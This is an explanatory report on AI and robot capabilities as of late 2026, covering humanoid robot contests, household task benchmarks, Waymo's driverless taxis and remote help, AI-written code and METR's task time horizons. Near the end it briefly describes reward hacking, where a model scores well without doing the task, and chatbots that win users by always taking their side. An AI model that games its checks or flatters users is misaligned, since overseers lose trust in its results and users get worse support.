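On 26 August 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in the final at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that a robot had run 8.86 seconds the day before. The 2025 winner took more than 20 seconds. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds.

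Robots also beat the human record over 400 metres by nearly five seconds, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026), and the 1,500-metre record by more than a minute. In April another robot had already beaten the human record for the half-marathon (DW, 2026). The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave robots an even chance of outrunning the fastest people over 5 km by 2033. Robots have now beaten people at both shorter and longer distances, so the forecast was probably too cautious.

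Humanoid Guide's *Tiangong Ultra runs 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in Beijing* notes that the Reuters report of the run didn't specify how the robot was controlled or how officials timed it. The sprinting robots were bad at stopping, and according to the Australian broadcaster SBS, they slammed into a thick mat the organisers had placed beyond the finish line.

Still, robots have made real progress, much of it through simulation, where a robot can fall a million times without breaking anything. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, says in a discussion published by AIhub (2026) that most modern humanoids learn to walk in a simulator and then transfer the skill to the real world.

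This works because a floor is easy to simulate. The head of one robotics company told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that "the floor doesn't do anything". A programmer mainly has to specify its shape and how hard and slippery it is, and these stay much the same while the robot runs across it.

When a robot touches a bag of crisps, the film crumples, the air moves to one end, and the crisps shift and break. Where the fingers press changes how the bag bulges, which affects how well they hold it. A robot trained in a simulator that gets any of this slightly wrong can learn a grip that fails on a real bag. Handling objects also leaves less room for error than moving around. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

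In 1998 Moravec listed locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the last abilities that machines would master. Locomotion has since moved ahead, although both abilities evolved long ago. This favours the theory that data and feedback decide the order over the theory that evolutionary age does. The decisive test would be walking over rough ground, whereas a running track is flat and predictable. The robot maker Unitree has shown a humanoid walking through snow at −47°C for several hours, but that was the company's own demonstration.

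The Beijing event also included practical tasks, where the robots did worse. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reports that they struggled to hammer nails.

### Holson's Humanoid Olympics

The first Beijing games, in 2025, disappointed Holson because he thought people wanted robots to do chores. That September he proposed 15 tasks, most of which an eight-year-old could do. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot has to complete a task without human control, in an uncut video at normal speed. It may take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

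He chose tasks he thought existing methods couldn't handle. Operators couldn't feel forces through their controls, robots had almost no sense of touch, and most systems did little with their fingers except open and close them. He estimated their precision at 1 to 3 cm, which is enough to fold a towel but not to turn a key.

Physical Intelligence published its attempts on 22 December, about three and a half months later. The table shows who had completed each task by January 2026.

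| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier form |
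| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: only with a tool, against the rules |
| Wet work | Wipe a worktop: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence therefore completed ten tasks, or 11 counting the orange, the number Scientific American gives. The task involving a key is also debatable, because Holson had wanted the keys dropped into the robot's hand, but the company's robot picked its key up from a table. He has kept a one-handed version of the original challenge open.

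Physical Intelligence reports in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that its robots succeeded in an average of 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the average task. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts got about 42% of the way on average (0.20 ÷ 0.48).

The robots were also slow, taking four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, according to Understanding AI. For the sock, the company trained its model on 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data. Each demonstration therefore took nearly three minutes, even though a person was controlling the robot. This suggests that much of the slowness may come from the grippers and the remote controls, and an AI that learns by copying can't do much about that.

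The company also tested how much prior robot training mattered. It fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, trained on pictures and text but not on robot data, on the same tasks. That version never succeeded and made only 9% progress on average. The result counts against the idea that progress in language models will by itself produce capable robots, but it doesn't show that knowledge from text is useless, because the successful version had that knowledge too.

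Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half. The robots spread peanut butter and turned a key using cameras near their fingers, which show how far the knife bends and how much it squashes the bread. Holson had thought these tasks would require a sense of force. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15.

In January 2026, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* set 15 harder tasks, including catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, opening a granola bar, making a bed, and helping a person carry a coffee table through a door. The hardest may be putting on a duvet cover, which a robot has 46 minutes to finish. As of early September 2026, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the tasks.

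Figure's 30-home test later that month also included making a bed. Holson's version requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows, so a robot that passed Figure's test wouldn't necessarily earn his bronze medal. Still, companies are now close enough to completing the bed-making task on the second list that the details of its rules matter.

### Why a video proves little

A robot can win a medal with a single success, so a medal is weak evidence of reliability. If a robot succeeds in 5% of attempts, a company that films 45 attempts has about a 90% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.95^45). Holson's ban on cuts prevents the company from joining the best parts of several attempts, but the company can still choose which attempt to submit.

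Other videos have fewer safeguards. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, notes that a company can arrange the scene to avoid whatever its robot can't do, or edit the film to make the robot look faster. Some robots in impressive demonstrations aren't working on their own. When Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a party in October 2024, people were almost certainly controlling them remotely.

Viewers also assume that a robot with one skill has the other skills a person would have. A robot that does backflips may be unable to pick up a can of Coke, which anyone who can do a backflip could do, because its developers trained the two skills separately. Rodney Brooks made this point to Scientific American after the half-marathon, saying that one performance "fools us into thinking" that a machine has a person's general competence.

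A long uncut recording is better evidence than a short edited one. Figure filmed a humanoid sorting parcels for an hour and claimed 95% accuracy, and viewers could at least see the mistakes. Independent tests would be better still, but they are expensive because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes a cheaper option called RoboArena, a service that runs competing models in pairs and ranks them the way chess players are ranked.

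According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to assess models often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which could skew the ranking if they did so selectively. Even a fair ranking would only compare robots with one another, so the best robot could still be far worse than a person.

### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain's February 2026 assessment for Epoch AI is the broadest recent one. They examined how reliably, quickly and cheaply robots could do 14 tasks without human control, and whether the skills carried over to new places and objects. For each task they considered the best robot of any shape, including wheeled machines, fixed arms and drones.

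Their scale has five levels. At the lowest level, early research, robots have done only fragments of the task. At the second, "limited in the lab", they have shown the separate skills, but under severe constraints. At the third, "validated in the lab", they can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions. The top two levels are pilot use and full commercial use.

| Task | Level | Evidence |
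|---|---|---|
| **Industrial** | | |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Limited in the lab | Robots can plug cables into exposed ports, but none has tried the whole job inside a cramped case |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | One robot positions planks while a person does all the screwing |
| Insert small objects precisely | Limited in the lab | ByteDance's robot threads shoelaces with 83% success, about five times slower than a person |
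| Sort parcels on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | Figure's one-hour recording, at about a quarter of human speed |
| Pick and place varied items | Commercial use | Over 99% success in warehouses, according to roboticists interviewed for the assessment |
| **Household** | | |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots have grilled meat and made a sandwich, but no general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad |
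| Water plants | Limited in the lab | A humanoid poured water on the leaves and the floor |
| Clean a kitchen | Limited in the lab | Figure's robot loads plates into a dishwasher, but not forks |
| Take out the rubbish | Limited in the lab | No robot has taken the bag out of an indoor bin and closed it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Physical Intelligence claims 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans |
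| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Physical Intelligence's robot puts things away and makes beds, but often not at the first try |
| **Navigation** | | |
| Take a person through a building | Pilot use | Self-driving wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at an airport |
| Deliver food | Pilot use | Wheeled robots and drones serve small areas |
| Inspect things underwater | Commercial use | Submersibles film at depths of up to 300 metres |

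All three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot use, compared with one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects. That task, warehouse picking, is simple, and a company can design the warehouse around its robot.

Taking the best robot for each task makes sense for predicting which jobs robots might do, because a warehouse doesn't need its robot to water plants. But it overstates embodied ability, because the top ratings belong to a robot arm and a submersible, and neither could do the other's job. An ordinary adult can do nearly all the industrial and household tasks in the table.

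Some requirements were also below human performance. For example, a laundry robot could take ten times as long as a person and still pass. Some of the reliability estimates are indirect. Nobody publishes a success rate for the submersibles, so Rivière and Denain infer one from the vehicles' years of commercial use.

Some household ratings may have risen since February. Figure's results in 30 homes are stronger evidence on tidying and bed-making than anything available then.

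### New homes and new objects

A robot that has learned to fold one shirt on one table may not be able to fold other shirts. Holson warns that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimates that each step towards wider use takes about ten times as much data, so collecting it takes weeks or months instead of days.

Robot models may work fairly well in homes that are new to them. Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0.5, on data from about 104 homes. According to the company, it did almost as well in unfamiliar homes as a model trained in those homes. The next version, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home.

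Changes in the objects themselves may be harder. Rivière and Denain note that nobody has systematically tested kitchen robots on a nearly full dishwasher or on food that has dried onto a plate. A person who can wash one plate can wash nearly any plate, but a robot may have learned only the movements that remove fresh ketchup. The company Galbot had to retrain its robot for each new item in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that the writer for Understanding AI visited in May.

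Robots also cannot always pass their skills to one another. The copying that Moravec expected works between identical machines, but The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) explains why it often fails between different ones. A fixed arm can reach across a table without risk of falling, while a humanoid making the same movement has to shift its hips and feet to keep its balance. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot to find out what they can learn from one another.

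Homes also involve a very large number of different tasks. Stanford researchers built BEHAVIOR, a simulated benchmark of 1,000 household activities, based on what people say they need. Stanford's *Announcing the 1st BEHAVIOR Challenge @ NeurIPS 2025* acknowledges that even the best robot-learning systems struggled with the length and complexity of these activities. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that robots failed at about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's latest AI Index. Figure's robot failed less often, 44% of the time, but on three chores the company had trained it to do. A failure rate for housework depends mostly on which tasks the testers include.

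### Long tasks and memory

The most impressive demonstrations last a few minutes, but people also do physical jobs that take hours, such as rebuilding an engine or fitting kitchen cabinets. For these jobs, a robot must keep track of what it has done, such as which bolts it has already tightened. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes by summarising its earlier observations as text. A summary may be enough to record that the onions are chopped, but it could easily leave out which of four identical screws was loose.

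The company DYNA Robotics says that its system folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 1.7 minutes, with a success rate of 99.4% and no human help. The trial is good evidence of endurance, but not of an ability to do a job with many different steps, because the robot needs no record of earlier napkins to fold the next one.

Some developers want a language model to make the plan and a vision-language-action model to control the movements. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning, while companies like his build skills that take five to ten minutes to carry out. GPT-6 Astra's results in the simulated household suggest that planning is further along than handling objects.

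But the two parts don't yet work together very well. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had language models supervise a vision-language-action model that controlled a robot arm. Newer language models were better than older ones at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. Even so, the arm usually did slightly worse with the best supervisors than with none. These supervisors helped only on tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't do alone.

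The division also assumes that the plan doesn't depend on anything learned while carrying it out. Someone who finds a stripped screw while taking a cabinet apart may need to change the order of the remaining steps. A planner that receives only a failure report would have trouble choosing a new order.

Battery life also limits two-legged robots, which typically run for a few hours before they need recharging. Second Thoughts says this is easy to work around with spare batteries or a cable, but that overheating is a serious problem because a human-sized robot produces about twice as much heat as a person.

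### Hands and touch

The human hand can bend and turn in about two dozen separate ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it on one of these measures. Second Thoughts mentions hands with 27 such movements and fingertips with thousands of sensors, but none that combines the flexibility, sensitivity and strength of a human hand. No sensors small enough for thousands to fit on a fingertip have survived heavy use.

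More joints don't always improve a robot, because something has to control them. In 2008 Holson worked on a robot with a 22-joint hand on one arm and a large two-fingered gripper on the other, and he used the gripper for most tasks. Physical Intelligence also used simple pincers, with no force sensing, which shows that software can make up for much missing hardware.

Software can't make up for every hardware limitation. One company's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. Those two failures don't measure the AI's ability, because no software could have succeeded with the same gripper. Cameras also can't help a robot find keys at the bottom of a pocket, which people do by touch alone. Figure has given Helix 02 both touch sensors and cameras in its palms, though its demonstration doesn't show how much the sensors contribute.

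Teleoperation is a rough way to test a robot's hardware separately from its software. An operator who can't feel what the robot is touching may fail at a chore even when the robot's hand is capable of it, so the test can make the hardware look worse than it is.

### Compared with an ordinary adult

Robots fall well short of an ordinary adult on all four measures below. Almost all the robot figures come from the companies that built the robots.

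| Measure | Robots | Ordinary adult |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 52% on Holson's tasks; 56% on three chores in unfamiliar homes; about 99% on napkins and plain towels | Probably close to 100% on most of these |
| Speed | Usually two to ten times slower at housework | The standard of comparison |
| Variety | Three chores for Figure's system; ten of Holson's tasks for Physical Intelligence, with extra training for each | Hundreds of tasks, and new ones after a few demonstrations |
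| Length of task | Several minutes | Hours |

Low speed and low reliability compound. If a robot takes five times as long as a person and succeeds 52% of the time, and each failure takes as long as a success, it needs on average nearly ten times as long per finished job (5 ÷ 0.52). Someone also has to tidy up after the failures. Slowness alone may not matter to an owner who is out all day, as Rivière and Denain point out, but it would count against the robot under a time limit that nine in ten adults can meet.

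The best success rates also come from the narrowest tasks. No robot has shown 99% reliability across varied chores in strangers' homes, which is much closer to what the embodied milestone requires.

In January 2026 Holson described robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". That is an improvement on 1988, when Moravec thought machines couldn't match a one-year-old, though neither comparison comes from a test on children.

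The adult column in the table is partly guesswork too, because these trials rarely include a representative group of people. Holson times himself, so the baseline for each of his tasks is a single roboticist. People may also be less reliable at some chores than we assume. Holson succeeds only two times out of three at one of his newer tasks, sliding a fried egg from the pan onto a plate without breaking the yolk.

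## What deployed systems do without human help

Figure chose the three chores for its 30-home test, and Holson chose his own medal events, but a system in daily use has to deal with whatever turns up. A driverless taxi has to cope for years with power cuts, fireworks crowds and police officers directing traffic by hand. Its owner also pays for its mistakes, its idle hours and the staff who help it, and most tests leave out these costs.

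How widely a system is used is a poor measure of its ability, because use also depends on price, law, habit and trust. In January 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, asked to carry passengers in more of California, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the request 198 days later. During that time, Waymo's service area would have reflected the regulator's pace as much as the cars' driving ability. Companies also choose where to start, so even the real conditions their systems face are partly selected.

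### Code written by AI

Programming is the clearest case of AI doing expert cognitive work in wide use. Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's merged code (code added to the shared version of a program) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both figures come from the companies themselves, which sell AI coding tools.

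A share like this can rise without AI replacing any human work. If a team still writes its usual 100 lines a day and AI adds 400, AI's share is 80%. It would also be 80% if the team cut its own writing to 20 lines and AI wrote the other 80.

Output is a better measure. He and colleagues found in July 2026 that merged output per developer had doubled at one firm, but customers can't use merged code until somebody releases it. In results MIT Sloan published in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release took about twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

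Either much of the extra code was not very useful, or writing code was never the slowest part of making software. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. The second explanation fits the research agents that did all the engineering for their papers but judged their own results badly.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is the strongest example of a physical AI skill in wide use. Waymo's public service reached 14 American cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, the company announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo reported 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, ten times as many as in May 2024 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*).

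Driverless cars took 33 years to go from a freeway demonstration to public service. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News. By comparison, the share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from almost nothing to four-fifths in about 15 months. One difference is that a car has to be safe before its human driver is removed, while a programmer can discard a bad draft.

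Driverless cars worked by the end of 2024 but provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, while the superforecaster Dan Mayland expected 2.2%. He argues that ability grows faster than its use, because each new city has its own rules and companies have to build the cars.

Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. They had about three crashes of the second kind, where human drivers would have had about 58. Human drivers in these areas have such a crash roughly once every 4.8 million miles, so no trial with a few hundred attempts could have measured the difference.

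Waymo did the analysis itself, although it used public crash reports that other researchers can check. The analysis assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. A more serious limitation is that the human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars have had some of their worst problems.

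In mid-November 2026 California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three of them had entered closed construction zones in one city, and that the state called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said that nobody had crashed or been hurt in the closed lanes, so a crash rate would not count these failures.

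Crash rates also leave out most illegal driving around school buses. One school district in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo sent out a software fix, but Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* says most of the incidents under federal investigation happened afterwards. The company says it has had no citations since March 2026. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and these reports don't compare their rate with Waymo's.

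Driving tests a little social ability as well as embodied ability, and several of these failures involved people as much as roads. A driver who sees an officer waving traffic through, for example, has to work out what the officer wants. In another November recall, Waymo changed how its cars respond to such signals after one followed an officer's directions and had a collision when something briefly obstructed the officer. Brooks points out that bystanders can't communicate with the cars as they can with a human driver.

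Driverless taxis hardly test AI's ability to handle objects. If a passenger leaves a door open, the car can't close it, so a gig worker has to come and shut it.

### How often the cars need help

Waymo employs remote staff who answer questions from its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. They see what a car sees and give advice, which the car can reject. In Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company says these workers have never driven its taxis remotely on American roads.

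Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven self-driving companies how often staff step in, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. California's data now provide a partial answer for Waymo. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops with remote help between July and September, about four for every 100 rides.

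That ratio overstates how often passengers are affected, because the cars drove nearly half their miles without one. The cars needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, and the average ride was 4.25 miles. If they needed help equally often with and without passengers, this happened about twice in every 100 rides.

At California's rate, the four million miles Waymo was driving each week in February would produce about 20,000 stops. With 70 people on duty around the clock, each would handle fewer than two an hour. That is a light load on an ordinary day, but 70 people are too few when many cars need help at once.

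On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. By about five o'clock there were too many requests for the staff to answer promptly, and some cars sat at intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service an hour later.

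Between noon and 11 p.m., cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Many of the cars could probably have crossed safely without requesting help, so the need for help came partly from Waymo's caution. The company has since added a way to alert its cars that an area has lost power.

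Human help can also make a car's driving worse. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

Other companies' cars seem to depend more on people. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, and a California official said in March that the company "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" there, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Most of the American evidence that driverless taxis work therefore comes from Waymo.

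### Robots at work and at home

General-purpose robots are at a much earlier stage. Understanding AI reported that the Galbot robot in the Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse took around 40 seconds to pick up each box and drop it into a chute, or about 90 boxes an hour. Galbot says its newer installations are twice as fast. The robot also has to be retrained for each new product, which is a serious drawback in a warehouse whose stock keeps changing.

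Understanding AI adds that conventional machines already do most of the single tasks that would justify so much effort. A new robot therefore has to handle variety to be worth buying, which is what current robots do worst. The Galbot robot may have been doing useful work, but a company could keep its job narrow.

Humanoid robots had barely moved beyond trials by mid-2026. NDTV describes Boston Dynamics' Atlas at Hyundai and Hexagon's AEON at a BMW site as trials, not finished products. A manufacturer may run a trial to find out whether a robot can do a job, so a humanoid's presence in a factory doesn't show that it can replace a worker.

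1X launched its home robot Neo in October 2025 as ready for consumers, but a person off to one side was controlling it. Remote control could still make a useful service, since the operator doesn't have to live nearby, but it doesn't count as progress by the robot's software towards the embodied milestone.

Simpler robots need far less supervision. Brooks says his company's warehouse robots work across North America with no remote operators, and that another company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. A robot vacuum can work alone because its job is narrow and a missed patch of floor does little harm. Brooks knows of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. Working without help is therefore evidence of human-level ability only if the job requires that ability.

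### Chatbots for company

The number of people who use chatbots for company or support depends heavily on the definition. LEAP's forecast of AI companionship started from 6% of adults. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reported that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once, and that about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, including practising conversation.

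*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships or personal reflection. But users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so that share would amount to about 340 million a week. These figures exclude apps built specifically for companionship.

None of these figures shows that a chatbot comforts people as well as a friend does. A chatbot is cheap and always available, and people can talk to it without worrying about being a burden. For many users the alternative may be talking to no one, so a chatbot doesn't have to be very good to be worth using. People also confided in ELIZA in the 1960s, although it did little more than turn their sentences into questions.

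A chatbot can even become popular because it gives bad support. Someone who has fallen out with her sister may prefer a chatbot that always takes her side over a friend who suggests she apologise. To judge a chatbot's ability from its use, researchers would need to know how the quarrel turned out, and how people in similar quarrels fared when they talked to a friend.

### Where people still supervise

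| Use | People still involved |
|---|---|
| AI-written code | Developers who decide what to build and are responsible for the result |
| Waymo's taxis | About one remote adviser on duty for every 43 cars, plus staff who collect stuck cars and close doors |
| Neo at its launch | One operator for one robot |
| Humanoids in factories | Staff running the trials |
| Robot vacuum cleaners | Usually nobody except the owner |
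| Companion chatbots | Usually nobody except the user |

Deployment has partly followed the order seen in tests. Robots that travel entered service before robots that handle varied objects, as Epoch AI's ratings of 14 tasks would suggest. The use of AI for coding also spread quickly, and code is expert work that a computer can partly check by running it.

The amount of supervision a system gets matches its test results less closely. Models beat specialists on hard exam questions, yet developers are still responsible for the code those models write. Companion chatbots talk to people without supervision, although no trial has shown that they can support someone over several weeks as well as an ordinary friend. Supervision probably depends more on who notices a mistake and who is held responsible for it than on test results. When a driverless taxi hits someone, there is a police report and possibly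 a lawsuit. If a chatbot gives a lonely person bad advice, there may be no record of the harm, and the company may never hear about it.

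## Whether scaling and reasoning trends lead to all four abilities

Tests and deployments show what AI could do by late 2026, but a forecast also needs a rate of progress. Forecasters most often quote the rate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, and these estimates have risen so steeply that many people use them to predict when AGI will arrive. Most of the tasks involve software, so the estimates are direct evidence about only one of the four abilities, expert-level thinking.

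### How METR measures a time horizon

To rate most of its tasks, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or computer security to do them, and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from *t*, the time people need:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

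The model has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The number *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, measured by how long it takes a person. The model usually finishes several times faster.

A model can consistently succeed or fail at individual tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR examined its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and found that it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

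Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

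Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was double GPT-5.2's, but its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer. Chance could explain why the two gains differ so much, since the confidence intervals are very wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who calls the measurement "extremely noisy". But if the estimates are right, Opus 4.6 could sometimes do much harder tasks than GPT-5.2 without being much more reliable.

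Extending the Opus 4.6 curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 19 seconds. METR publishes no 99% figures, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The 19-second figure therefore only illustrates how much the horizon depends on the required success rate.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

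### From 16 hours to a working year

METR (2026) reports that the 50% horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The often-quoted figure of four months is close to the 131-day estimate. If the horizon was exactly 16 hours in early May 2026 and doubles every 89 days, it will be 16 × 2^(*d*/89) hours after *d* days. The table counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

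| Doubling time | Horizon in May 2027 | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 275 hours | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| Four months | 128 hours | June 2027 | September 2028 |

The doubling time has the largest effect on these dates. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon wouldn't reach a working year until February 2030. METR corrected a mistake in March 2026, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026), which would delay each date in the table by only four to six weeks.

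The starting point is also uncertain, because 16 hours is the limit of METR's measurements. If the true horizon was already 64 hours, every date would come six to eight months earlier. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

The calculation assumes that each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that AI has almost as much trouble with a 2-minute task as with a 30-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes in 2024, so the 89-day trend begins in the range where doublings were easier.

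Progress was still fast after that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later. That is a doubling every 3.3 months, although the uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 estimate means the doubling time could be anywhere from two to five months.

### What the tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified so a program can score them. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that none involves dealing with another agent and very few penalize mistakes. A model could therefore reach a time horizon of a working year without having to calm a customer or lift a box. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scoring covered the whole result, not just what a program could check.

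In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

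Horizons are much shorter in the records of AI companies' own work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real internal tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Benchmark trends imply horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of that gap comes from how METR times people. Someone who already knows the code may finish up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR pays, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. If horizons at work also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would close in about 20 months. But Naam finds that horizons at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October. Employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

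### What each ability can learn from

AI has improved fastest at mathematics and code because developers can train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose a model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and a program finds that three are correct. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in those three. Nobody has to read the solutions, so the developer can repeat the process millions of times. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

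Even automatic checks can mislead. Software may pass every test without doing what its user needs. A model may also find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and METR's staff review suspicious attempts for it. A proof checker can also approve a statement that differs from the one in the paper, which the Cambridge team said happened with the Navier–Stokes proof.

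For emotional and social skill, developers mostly rely on human ratings. People choose the better of two replies, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. If that model gives the replies scores of *A* and *B*, the predicted probability that people will prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^(*B* − *A*)), or about 88% when the first scores two points higher. The second model can then score millions of replies that no person has read.

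These scores can mislead in the same way as a chatbot's popularity, because they measure what people like at the time, which may not be what helps them. Lv and colleagues suspect that training on ratings teaches models to imitate the language of empathy without understanding the person. Their experiment can't confirm this because it compared different finished models, not the same model before and after such training.

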